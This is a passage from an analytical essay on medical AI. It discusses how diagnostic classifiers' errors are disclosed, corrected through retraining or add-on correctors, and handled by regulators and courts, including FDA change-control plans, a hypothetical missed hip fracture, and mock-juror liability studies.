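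Their clearest finding was that recalls were more common among devices that combined software with equipment (29 of 239, or 12.1%) than among those that were software alone (14 of 664, or 2.1%). Deng's argument is about classifiers, but a recalled scanner with an AI feature may have had a mechanical fault, and error-free training would not have prevented that recall. The problem companies and users reported most often for recalled devices was use the manufacturer had not expected, which affected 12 devices, while 10 had problems with their output.

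Recalls may also miss many wrong diagnoses. By November 2024, the FDA had received 489 reports of adverse events for the 691 devices: 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death. Staff notice when a scanner stops working, but they may never connect a late cancer diagnosis with the program that marked the X-ray as normal. The low number of reported injuries is therefore weak evidence, both for the claim that AI devices rarely harm patients and for Deng's view that conventionally trained ones are unacceptable.

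### Declaring accuracy in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and to state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. The instructions must also describe known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people. A medical device that contains AI, or is itself an AI system, counts as high-risk if EU device law requires an independent assessment of it. This includes most diagnostic software.

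The Act sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate" and does not require zero errors, but it does require training, validation and test data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors". This resembles Deng's language, but it concerns errors in the data, not whether the model reproduces the labels. A developer can comply by checking the labels carefully, even if the model then disagrees with some of them. A model that reproduces every label in a carelessly labelled archive would meet Deng's standard but could breach the Act. The Act's data requirements also presuppose separate test data, which Deng considers pointless.

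As adopted, the Act applied these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until August 2028 at the latest. In December it proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk duties would not apply directly, and the Commission would add requirements through device law. As of late 2026, manufacturers therefore do not yet have to declare accuracy under the Act. Existing EU device law already requires the instructions to state a device's performance characteristics, and it allows risks that are reasonable given the benefits.

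In the United States, FDA does not review some medical software. A 2016 law removed several kinds of software from the legal definition of a device, including some programs that advise clinicians and let them check the basis for the advice. Programs that analyse medical images remain devices. In January 2026 FDA revised its guidance on decision software to say that it did not intend to enforce device rules for some programs that give clinicians a single recommendation when only one option is medically appropriate. An X-ray classifier like the one in Deng's example would still need FDA's authorisation, but a program that suggests a diagnosis from written notes might not, even if its mistakes were just as harmful.

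A separate US health department rule could have made up for part of this. From January 2025, it required suppliers of certified electronic record systems to tell users about the predictive tools they supplied, including how the developer had tested them for validity and fairness. In December 2025 the department proposed removing this requirement to reduce the burden on suppliers. Without it, a hospital using a prediction tool outside the FDA's remit would have to get the error rate through its contract with the supplier or measure the rate itself.

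## Correcting errors after a system is in use

A device with a published error rate will keep making errors in hospitals, and some of them will be discovered. Deng therefore adds a second demand, that medical AI "must be able to retrain to eliminate future errors". The aim is sound, but retraining is only one step in correcting an error, and it can introduce new errors while removing old ones. Those new errors would be very hard to find without separate test data, which Deng objects to.

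### From a missed pneumonia to a corrected program

If a program reads the chest X-ray of a woman with pneumonia as normal, six things have to happen before a correction can help patients like her everywhere.

| Step | Who has to act | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | Doctor or patient | She goes to another hospital, and nobody compares her diagnosis with the program's output |
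| Report it | Doctor | The doctor does not know where to send a report |
| Establish the right answer | Specialists | Experts disagree about the X-ray |
| Change the program | Developer | The change removes this error but causes others |
| Check the change | Developer | The test has too few patients to reveal the new errors |
| Install the new version | Developer and hospitals | Some hospitals keep the old one |

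When a program misses a disease, the correction process probably fails most often at the start, because patients whom the program has cleared may get no further tests that would reveal the error. Most of the errors that reach the developer could therefore be false alarms. If the developer retrained the program only on these, it might become more likely to clear patients and so miss more disease.

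Doctors who notice an error may not report it. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems*, interviewed ten physicians about a hypothetical AI system that recommends drug doses. Several were unsure whether or how they should report its errors, and one worried about how a record of rejecting its advice might look in a lawsuit. Most said they would ignore the system when it disagreed with them. Ignoring a wrong recommendation protects the patient, but it doesn't alert the developer to the error. Ten interviews are too few to show how common these attitudes are.

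Hospitals can rely less on individual reports if they routinely compare the program's outputs with later diagnoses and re-examine a random sample of cleared patients. According to *From Bench to Bedside*, FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices discusses plans for such monitoring. Corrections can still take years to reach every hospital, as the unresolved recalls mentioned earlier suggest.

### Errors that retraining should leave alone

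After specialists confirm that the woman had pneumonia, the developer still has to ask whether a better program would have caught it. In the earlier example, 10% of patients with similar-looking X-rays had pneumonia. The program with the fewest errors clears all of these patients, so it misses pneumonia in 100 of every 1,000.

If the woman is one of those 100, correcting her case can make the program worse. In Deng's scheme, her X-ray, now labelled "pneumonia", gets its own cell in the space of possible images, and the program will flag every new patient whose X-ray falls inside it. If those patients have the same 10% risk, the program will be wrong about 900 in every 1,000 of them. If the cell is too small to contain anyone else's X-ray, the correction has no effect on other patients.

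A hospital might still prefer to flag all these patients, because missing a pneumonia can be much worse than a false alarm. That is a decision about the alarm threshold, and one missed case is a poor reason to change it. A duty to investigate every error and correct those that a better program could avoid would not force such changes, unlike a duty to retrain after every error.

### What retraining does to other patients

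Developers of large systems can rarely retrain them to correct each avoidable error, according to *High-Dimensional Separability for One- and Few-Shot Learning* (Gorban, Grechuk and colleagues, 2021). To preserve what the program already does well, developers have to train it on all the old data as well as the new case, which takes a lot of computing. Even then new errors may appear, and nobody knows in advance how likely this is. Training on the new cases alone is quicker but risks "catastrophic forgetting", in which a program loses earlier abilities as it learns new ones.

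An update regression is a case that the old version of a program got right and the new version gets wrong. Deng's cumulative training protects the stored cases from regressions, but not new patients.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 | 9,500 |
| Old version wrong | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Total | 9,600 | 400 | 10,000 |

Errors fall from 500 to 400, and the company can truthfully advertise a 20% improvement. But the new version is wrong about 200 people whom the old version would have diagnosed correctly. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these cases negative flips and measures them as a share of all cases:

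negative flip rate = 200 / 10,000 = 2%

This rate cannot exceed the new version's error rate, so it tends to look small for accurate programs. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore divides it by that error rate. Here the result is 2% / 4%, or 50%, which means the update caused half of the new version's errors.

Regressions, in which an updated model gets wrong what the old one got right, are common. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them across several text-classification tasks, even when developers had changed the training process only very slightly. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high rate of them when developers add new data to the old and retrain, which is essentially what Deng recommends.

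*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Fibresolve, a program that looks for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (lung scarring with no known cause) in CT scans. The old version used only the scan, while the new one also uses age, sex and a breathing test. The published figures imply that errors on the same 300 patients fell from 78 to 72. The two versions disagreed about ten patients, so the update must have corrected eight errors and introduced two. With so few disagreements, the difference could easily be due to chance.

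The new version probably has few regressions partly because it combines the old model with another one instead of replacing it. Other research has found that combining models reduces regressions. Developers can also give extra weight during training to cases that the old version got right. However, a program that stays close to its predecessor also keeps most of its faults. The new Fibresolve still missed 46 of the 83 patients with the disease.

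A new error can be more dangerous than an old one, because doctors have had time to learn the old one. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes an earlier argument by Bansal and colleagues that an update can make an AI system more accurate and still lead its users to make worse decisions. A radiologist who has learned to check behind the heart for the old version's errors has no reason to suspect that the new version misses small pneumonias near the collarbone.

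A developer who followed Deng's advice and trained on every labelled case could not produce the table above, so they would discover the 200 regressions only when patients were harmed or doctors caught the mistakes.

### Adding a corrector

Another option is to leave the program unchanged and add a small second program that steps in when the first is likely to be wrong. Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, call this a corrector and set four requirements for an ideal one. It should:

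- be simple
- do no damage where the original program works well
- learn quickly, without repeated rounds of training
- be able to correct new mistakes without undoing earlier corrections.

The corrector has two parts: a classifier that picks out situations in which the original program is likely to be wrong, and a rule that gives a different answer in those situations. When someone finds another mistake, the developer can add a second corrector on top of the first. If a corrector does harm, the hospital can remove it and restore the original program, which is much harder after retraining.

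A corrector can learn from a single mistake because, in high-dimensional data, a flat boundary can usually separate one point from almost all the others. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. Suppose these points are spread evenly over the surface of a sphere, and the corrector places its boundary halfway between the centre and the mistake. In three dimensions, a quarter of the other points would be on the same side as the mistake, and the corrector would disturb many right answers. In 100 dimensions, only about one point in 20 million would be. Gorban and colleagues prove similar results for much more general kinds of data. In earlier tests on a program that detects pedestrians in video, they removed mistakes in one step with almost no loss of the program's other abilities.

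The same geometry limits how much a corrector can help. If only one point in 20 million falls on the corrector's side of the boundary, the corrector will almost never act on another patient. It helps only if future mistakes cluster around the known one. They may well, since real data are much less evenly spread than points on a sphere, and Gorban and colleagues later extended the theory to clustered data. But a hospital would have to test whether a corrector built from one missed pneumonia catches any others.

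Tyukin, Tyukina and colleagues (2024), in *Weakly Supervised Learners for Correction of AI Errors with Provable Performance Guarantees*, describe a corrector that accepts or rejects each of the program's answers. A doctor could then decide the rejected cases. They prove a minimum for the chance that it accepts a right answer and another for the chance that it rejects a wrong one. The minimum for wrong answers depends on the number of known errors M used to build the corrector and the share Δ of those errors that the developer sets it to reject:

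minimum = the largest value of (Δ − ε)(1 − 2e^(−2Mε²)) for any ε between 0 and 1

If the developer sets Δ to 90%, the guaranteed minimum rejection rate for new errors is 57% with 20 known errors, 73% with 100 and 84% with 1,000. But if a program misses 6% of pneumonias, finding 100 misses requires establishing the correct diagnosis for about 1,700 people with pneumonia. The developer must also check the guaranteed minimum acceptance rate for right answers, because a corrector that rejected everything would catch every error.

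The guarantees hold only if new patients come from the same population as the cases used to build the corrector, so they may fail at a hospital with different scanners. The corrector must also be built from cases that were not used to build the original program. A developer who has trained the program on every labelled case has none left for the corrector and must wait for new errors to appear in use.

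### A correction that missed more cancers

*Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tests a method for correcting the most harmful mistakes. An added program uses the probabilities the original program gives each diagnosis to predict whether that program's answer is wrong. If it predicts an error, a second added program predicts whether the mistake is dangerous, which for skin lesions means confusing benign with malignant. If so, the system switches to the most probable diagnosis in the opposite category.

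On 1,512 images of skin lesions, this reduced dangerous errors by 34.1%, but all of the improvement came from one kind of error.

| | Original program | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Benign lesions called malignant | 153 | 75 |
| Malignant lesions called benign | 67 | 70 |
| All dangerous errors | 220 | 145 |

The correction spared many people a false alarm, but missed cancers rose by three. A hospital that saw only the 34.1% figure could easily believe that missed cancers had fallen. In tissue images from prostate biopsies, however, missed cancers did fall, from 136 to 115. A developer therefore has to report each kind of error separately after a correction, as after any other change.

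This method also requires the original program to make some errors on its training images. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates used those errors to teach the second added program to recognise dangerous mistakes.

### Language models

Language models are harder to correct in this sense because they answer in free text. Several answers may be right, and a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. One good answer after a correction is therefore weak evidence that the error is gone.

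A developer can train the model further on corrected answers. A hospital that buys access to another company's model usually can't, but it can change the standing instructions, supply the relevant guideline with each question or have a second program check the answers. Like correctors, these measures are easy to reverse, though they have no mathematical guarantees. They can also change answers to other questions. For example, an instruction to always consider a heart attack might prevent a fatal mistake but send many people with heartburn to hospital.

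*FlipGuard* (2024) deals with regressions that arise when developers train language models to give answers people prefer. It notes that earlier methods for preventing these regressions, or negative flips, were mostly for classification, where it is clear during training whether an answer is right. A hospital can at least keep a set of test questions, ask each one several times before and after every change, and have clinicians score the answers without knowing which version wrote them. It should also repeat the test when its supplier replaces the underlying model, which the supplier may do without being asked.

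### Patients treated by different versions

Correcting a system after it is in use means that patients with the same illness may get different answers depending on when and where they are examined. *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems* (Hatherley and Sparrow, 2023) discusses programs that keep learning while in use. Each copy changes over time, and copies at different hospitals come to differ because each learns from its own patients. Eventually, two hospitals that bought the same product could get different diagnoses from the same X-ray.

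Letting each hospital's copy of a system learn separately can be unfair if one copy improves while another does not. Developers can prevent this by training a single shared model on data from all the hospitals, and federated learning lets them do so without moving patients' records. But a shared model may work well for the majority and badly for a particular community, whereas a local copy could have adapted to that community. Hatherley and Sparrow do not think either choice is always right. Comparing error rates for the same groups of patients at each hospital would at least show which patients are worse off under a given choice.

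Hatherley and Sparrow also argue that doctors may be unable to tell what an update has changed. A doctor then can't judge how far to trust the program, or explain to a patient why its advice differs from last year's. They concede that doctors already cope with new tests and equipment, but a program may change faster than doctors can adapt. Doctors would find a note that the new version finds more pneumonias but does worse on portable X-rays much more useful than a list of changed parameters, which they probably don't need. A developer can write such a note only after testing both versions.

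Consent is a further difficulty when a program helps deliver treatment, as in robotic surgery. A patient who returns a year later may face different risks from the same machine, and the manufacturer may not know what they are. *Should the Use of Adaptive Machine Learning Systems in Medicine be Classified as Research?* argues that there is a strong initial case for classifying it this way and for treating the patients as research subjects. This is persuasive for a program that changes from one patient to the next, because nobody has tested the version each patient gets, but less so for an update that the developer has tested before release.

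### Programs that learn from their own mistakes in the wrong way

A program's wrong answers can enter its later training data as if they were right. Suppose the program reads X-rays from 1,000 people with pneumonia and misses 60 of them. Doctors catch 20 of the misses but accept the program's answer for the other 40 people, whose records now say "no pneumonia". If the developer takes new labels from the records, those 40 X-rays become examples of lungs without pneumonia. A program trained to match these labels perfectly would repeat all 40 mistakes, and a check against the labels would find no errors. One physician Mansi and Riedl interviewed feared this kind of "self-fulfilling prophecy".

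Treatment can distort the data even when every record is accurate. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would die and classed those with asthma as low risk. The usual explanation is that hospitals had treated the asthma patients so intensively that few died. If doctors had followed the program and treated them less, more would have died.

Developers can reduce the problem by taking labels from sources that the program has not influenced. For example, radiologists could read a random sample of X-rays without seeing the program's output, and hospitals could mark the diagnoses it influenced. This costs money every time, so developers will be tempted to use the records as they are. The risk is greatest when a system retrains automatically and nobody checks the labels. An attacker who fed such a system false data could affect every later patient.

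### Changes that FDA authorises in advance

Sundholm writes in *Navigating the Frontiers of MedTech* that, under FDA's traditional approach, each change to a program that keeps learning requires another review. Many developers are therefore likely to sell "locked" programs, which do not learn after approval. FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, in which a company describes future changes in its original application. If FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

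FDA completed its guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024, adding a section on version control, as RAPS (2024) reported. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the three parts that a plan must have:

- a description of the changes the company may make
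- a protocol for making and testing them, with criteria that each new version must meet
- an assessment of the benefits and risks.

Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain that a plan covers only the changes it specifies and that some other changes still require a new application. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that the device must remain safe and effective after the change, and that a plan includes requirements for labelling or notification.

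The Fibresolve update followed such a plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues report that the new version had to meet the original's targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. The company had to test it on patients who were not in the training data and show that neither figure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points.

That margin is generous, because with a large enough test, a version that was 6 points less sensitive could pass, although it would miss 60 more people in every 1,000 with the disease. The criteria also compare totals, so an update that corrected 300 errors and caused 200 new ones would pass easily. A plan could also limit these new errors, or negative flips. The size of the test matters too, because a new fault that affects one patient in 1,000 has a 74% chance of not appearing among 300 patients. Using the same 300 patients for every update would weaken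 the test further, because developers would gradually learn which changes do well on them.

Few companies use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had one. According to Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, Patryk Dabek and colleagues also found in a research letter that most manufacturers do not use the plans, and called this a "missed opportunity".

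Deng wants developers to have more freedom to retrain than the plans give them. A company would have to put each retrained version of its program through the whole protocol, so it would probably collect errors for some months, correct them together and test the result once. Patients would wait longer for each correction, but they would be less likely to get an update that did more harm than good. In the meantime, the company could warn doctors about the known errors.

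Sundholm doubts that plans can work for the most powerful adaptive systems, because their calculations are too complex for anyone to usefully describe future changes. This is a serious objection to approving a program that rewrites itself continuously, but a weaker one to approving occasional updates, because a company can specify what data it will add and what test the updated system must pass without predicting how the parameters will change. Deng's position on test data is harder to reconcile with the plans, because a developer who refuses to keep any patients' data out of training could not meet a protocol like Fibresolve's.

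### Who has to be able to correct errors

Requiring only that the model itself can be retrained excludes almost nothing, because a developer can train nearly any neural network further. Even without retraining, a lookup table like the one described earlier would stop a program from repeating its mistakes on stored X-rays. Deng's method offers more than most because it can fit all the stored cases every time, but that covers only the fourth of the six steps.

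For the other steps, a company needs money, staff to receive reports, specialists to establish the right answers, fresh cases for testing and a record of which version each hospital uses. A careful company can replace a locked program with a better one within months, but if a company closes, its program may never improve, even if it would be easy to retrain. Correcting errors is therefore better understood as a duty of the supplier, with the hospital responsible for reporting errors and installing updates.

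The program should record which version produced each result, and the company should keep old versions so that hospitals can go back to them. With these records, hospitals can also help patients who have already had a wrong answer. Suppose the 10,000 people in the example above were past patients of a hospital that had kept their X-rays. If the program gives only yes-or-no answers, running the new version on the old images would change the result for 500 people, including the 300 whom the old version got wrong. Doctors could review those 500 files and call back the patients who need treatment.

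## Legal liability for errors that were known

Reviewing old images helps patients whose illness is still treatable, but others will already have suffered lasting harm, and some of them will sue. Neither American nor European law forbids selling a medical device simply because it has a known error. But once a company, hospital or doctor knows about an error, a court can examine what they did next, and doing nothing is usually hard to defend. The law is therefore closer to the correctable and disclosed versions of Deng's third premise than to the strict one.

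In an invented case, a vendor learns in March that its program often misses hip fractures on X-rays from one model of scanner. It starts work on a correction but does not tell its customers. In June, a woman who has fallen goes to a hospital that uses this scanner. The program marks no fracture, the radiologist sees none either, and she goes home. She walks on the broken hip for a week, the bone shifts, and she needs a much bigger operation. The vendor ships the correction in September.

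### What the vendor should have done in March

The woman could sue the vendor for negligence. Sullivan and Schweikart (2019), in *Are Current Tort Liability Doctrines Adequate for Addressing Injury Caused by AI?*, quote the standard American definition, which is conduct that falls below what the law requires to protect others from unreasonable risk. She would have to prove that the vendor owed patients like her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a foreseeable injury.

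Foreseeability is often the hardest of these to prove with AI. Sullivan and Schweikart describe the worry that if designers cannot foresee how a system will behave, courts may not hold them liable, leaving injured patients with nobody to sue. The vendor's discovery in March removes most of this difficulty. The vendor could not have predicted this woman's injury, but it knew that people with broken hips would be examined on that scanner, and foreseeing the kind of harm is generally enough.

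A vendor that never looked for the fault could still be liable, because courts also consider what a careful company would have found out. Hashimoto, Marwaha and colleagues (2026) write in *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper for a society of American surgeons, that a developer could be sued for failing to validate a model rigorously on appropriate test data. A company that followed Deng's advice and set no test data aside would have no recorded errors, but a patient's lawyer could argue that failing to set data aside was itself a breach of duty.

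American courts sometimes judge a precaution with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the scanner fault causes 30 extra missed fractures a month across all the vendor's customers. Radiologists catch 20 of them, and the other ten patients each suffer harm worth $50,000. The expected harm is $500,000 a month, while an urgent warning to every customer might cost a few thousand dollars. The six months it took to correct the program may have been reasonable, but three months without a warning would be very hard to justify.

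The claim can still fail on causation, because the program misses some fractures on every scanner. If it misses 5% on other scanners and 20% on this one, about 15 of every 20 misses on this scanner are due to the fault. That gives a 75% chance that the fault caused this woman's missed diagnosis, and a civil claim generally requires more than 50%. If the program missed only 8% on this scanner, the chance would be about 38%, and she would need evidence about her own X-ray. She must also show that a warning would have made a difference. If no radiologist could have seen the fracture on that X-ray, her claim would probably fail.

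Knowledge of an error matters most for punitive damages, which a court can add to compensation to punish conduct much worse than carelessness. States' tests differ, but a common one is conscious disregard for people's safety. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had reduced from the jury's $125 million, over the Ford Pinto. The car's fuel tank had done badly in Ford's own crash tests and could have been made safer cheaply. If the fracture vendor's managers had decided to keep quiet until hospitals renewed their contracts, they would risk a similar verdict. A finding of ordinary negligence would be more likely if its engineers had been investigating in good faith but too slowly.

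### A defective design or a missing warning

The woman could also bring a product liability claim, which concerns the product more than the company's conduct. Sullivan and Schweikart list three kinds of defect, in a product's design, manufacture and warnings.

Under one test for prescription drugs and devices, which is unusually favourable to manufacturers, a design is defective only if its foreseeable risks are so great compared with its benefits that reasonable providers would not prescribe the product to "any class of patients". The fracture program works well on other scanners, so reasonable providers would use it for some patients and its design would probably pass. Some states have rejected this test, and many courts instead consider whether a safer design was feasible. Under either approach, a list of errors is not enough to make a design defective.

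The missing warning is a better basis for her claim. Hashimoto and colleagues write that a developer must explicitly warn users about known constraints, such as patient groups for whom nobody has validated the program. A warning in the manual that the program "may miss fractures" would probably not be enough, because radiologists would still not know which X-rays to check more carefully.

Device makers often rely on the learned intermediary doctrine, under which a manufacturer meets its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who then advises the patient. The doctrine does not protect a manufacturer that failed to warn doctors adequately. Sullivan and Schweikart quote a description of it as a rule that prevents patients from suing device makers directly, which is therefore too broad. The fracture vendor did not warn any doctors, so the doctrine would not help it.

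In 2019, Sullivan and Schweikart thought that product liability would apply to an AI system's hardware but not its software, because the software only informs a professional, who makes the decision. American courts have since become more willing to treat software as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the chatbot Character.AI to proceed. That case did not involve medical software, and many states have not settled whether software is a product, so a careful lawyer would plead negligence as well.

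### The September correction as evidence

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence would generally prevent the woman's lawyer from telling the jury that the vendor corrected the program three months after her injury. A plaintiff cannot use a measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. One reason for the rule is that companies might delay safety improvements if plaintiffs could use them as evidence of fault.

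The rule has limits that matter here:

- It does not cover what the vendor knew before the injury, so the test results and emails from March remain available.
- The plaintiff may use the correction for other purposes. If the vendor claims that no correction was feasible, she can show that it made one.
- It covers only measures taken after the injury in question. If another patient is harmed in October because a hospital has not installed the new version, that patient can use the September correction as evidence.

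States have their own rules of evidence, and some, including California, allow evidence of a later correction in strict product liability cases. But American law mostly encourages a company to correct a known error quickly. The correction is unlikely to count against the company in cases over earlier injuries, and each month of delay adds patients who were injured after the company knew of the error.

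Error rates also matter when judges decide which expert evidence a jury may hear. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court listed a method's "known or potential rate of error" among the factors to consider. If the woman's expert used a second AI program to show that her fracture was visible, the judge could ask how often that program reports fractures that do not exist. A perfect score on the program's training data would not establish that rate. The Supreme Court set no maximum error rate, and evidence from a method that sometimes errs can still be admitted.

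### Federal approval as a defence

A device maker can sometimes argue that federal approval blocks a patient's claim under state law, a defence called preemption. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval, FDA's most demanding route, blocks claims that would impose safety requirements that differ from FDA's or add to them. Patients can still sue if the maker broke the federal requirements.

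Few AI vendors can use this defence, because almost all AI devices are cleared through 510(k) and very few have premarket approval. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court allowed claims over a device cleared through 510(k), largely because that route tests whether a device is equivalent to an older one. The Court has not decided how far the defence covers devices authorised through De Novo, such as the eye test IDx-DR. The fracture program would almost certainly have gone through 510(k), so FDA's clearance would be evidence in the vendor's favour but would not end the case.

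### The hospital and the radiologist

The woman could also sue the hospital and the radiologist, and her chances against each depend heavily on who had received the information by June.

| Who knew about the fault in June | Who is most exposed | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor only | Vendor | It did not warn the people who could have protected her |
| The vendor and the hospital's managers | Hospital | It kept using the program on that scanner without telling its radiologists |
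| The vendor, the managers and the radiologist | Radiologist, and the hospital as employer | The radiologist relied on a result known to be unreliable |

A court can hold more than one party liable. Sullivan and Schweikart explain that a hospital answers for the negligence of its employees and can also be negligent itself, for example by failing to maintain adequate equipment. Hashimoto and colleagues apply this to AI, saying that a hospital could breach its duty by not installing necessary updates or by continuing to use a system that performs badly. The legal scholar Nicholson Price has proposed going further and requiring hospitals and clinicians to evaluate opaque programs before relying on them. Under that standard, a hospital that had never tested the fracture program on its own scanner could be liable even if the vendor had told it nothing.

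Courts compare the radiologist with a reasonable radiologist in the same circumstances. A radiologist who could not have known about the scanner fault would not be negligent for not knowing, but would still have to read the X-ray with ordinary care. Hashimoto and colleagues note that courts have held doctors liable for relying on faulty guidelines or diagnostic software, because doctors must check critical information for themselves. If most competent radiologists would have seen the fracture, the program's failure to flag it would be a weak excuse.

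A radiologist's liability may depend partly on whether the hospital required them to use the program. For *Drawing Out Legal Risks* (Mansi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), eight American lawyers analysed invented cases involving medical AI. In one case, a translation tool leaked private information. According to the analysis, a doctor whose workplace required the tool would need to investigate it less than a doctor who had chosen it. The same reasoning could apply to a missed fracture, although a privacy breach is a rather different kind of harm.

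Contracts can move the cost again. Hashimoto and colleagues point out that vendors may use disclaimers and indemnity clauses, under which a hospital agrees to cover the vendor's losses. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over a program that screened for heart abnormalities. The developer was not held liable because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The fracture vendor would probably have a similar clause, but it should be less persuasive here because the vendor withheld information that doctors needed to make those decisions well.

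That Alabama ruling dates from 2023. Court decisions about wrong diagnoses by medical AI are still rare, and Hashimoto and colleagues described formal precedent as scarce in June 2026. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that most malpractice claims settle privately or take years to reach a verdict. Researchers have therefore studied mock jurors instead of real verdicts.

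### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in the journal NEJM AI in May 2025. They gave 1,334 US adults a written case about a radiologist sued for missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. Each participant read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

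| Version | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, and 50% of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants judged the radiologist more harshly for missing an abnormality when AI had found it. When AI had missed it too, the verdicts were close to those without AI. Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in every comparison, although the effect was smaller for cancer. Bernstein suggests in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right, and that they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes errors.

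The participants' response to the 1% rate makes sense. If a program is very rarely wrong when it clears a scan, a bleed that it missed was probably hard to see. The response to the 50% rate is more questionable. If half of the program's positive results are wrong, a positive result still means a 50% chance of bleeding in the brain, which is a reason to look again very carefully. Some participants may have heard "wrong half the time" and concluded that the radiologist could ignore the warning.

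An error rate can also mislead a jury if it comes from the wrong group of patients. Suppose 10% of the people X-rayed for a suspected hip fracture have one, and the program correctly clears 90% of the others. If the program misses 5% of fractures, about 0.6% of its negative results are wrong. If it misses 20%, as it did on the faulty scanner, 2.4% are wrong. A lawyer who quoted the 0.6% in the June case would understate by a factor of four the chance that this woman's negative result was wrong.

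In a follow-up published in Nature Health in March 2026, the researchers tested whether the order of reading matters. They gave 282 people a case in which AI correctly flagged a brain bleed and the radiologist dismissed it. Nearly 75% found against the radiologist who had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. The patient suffered the same harm in both versions, so the extra reading changed only how careful the radiologist seemed.

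Reading every scan twice takes time, and Bernstein says in AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that each practice has to weigh that time against its legal risk. In the Penn State article, Baird warns that radiologists who fear being blamed for disagreeing with AI may order follow-up tests they do not think are needed, which worries patients and raises the cost of care.

These participants read a short text and gave individual opinions, whereas real jurors see the images, hear experts and argue with one another. The radiologist was also the only defendant, so the experiments do not show how a jury would treat a vendor that had known about the error for three months. Still, they suggest that doctors have a legal reason to want error rates published, which could partly offset a vendor's reasons for withholding them.

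### The American Medical Association's proposal

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to shift more liability away from doctors. In 2025 it supported limits on physicians' liability for AI errors, and on October 29, 2026, it published a framework that divides responsibility between physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI. According to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026), the AMA reasons that doctors have little control over how others build and introduce these tools, so nobody should expect them to shield patients from the harm. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets the indemnity clauses in vendors' contracts.

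Bettelheim reports that two weeks later the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when the product injures a patient. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Hospitals, insurers and technology vendors that require doctors to use a particular product should be responsible for any harmful errors that result.

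Under these rules, the woman in the hip fracture case would have a claim mainly against the vendor, and also against the hospital if it had required the program. That seems fair, because only the vendor knew about the fault. The disclosure rule might have prevented the injury if it required the vendor to report new limitations as it found them, not only those known at the time of sale.

The protection for physicians is harder to defend. A radiologist can use the program as intended and still overlook a fracture that most colleagues would have seen. If the law blocked the claim against the radiologist, the patient would have to prove a defect in the software, which is usually harder and more expensive. Doctors would also have less legal reason to check the program's results. A narrower rule could protect a doctor who had no warning of a fault and read the image competently, although ordinary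 negligence law should already do so.

Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor how AI systems perform. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has asked the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If both groups got what they want, nobody would have a clear duty to notice that a program was failing on one scanner.

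### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has dealt more directly with errors that come to light after a sale. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier products. Under either directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

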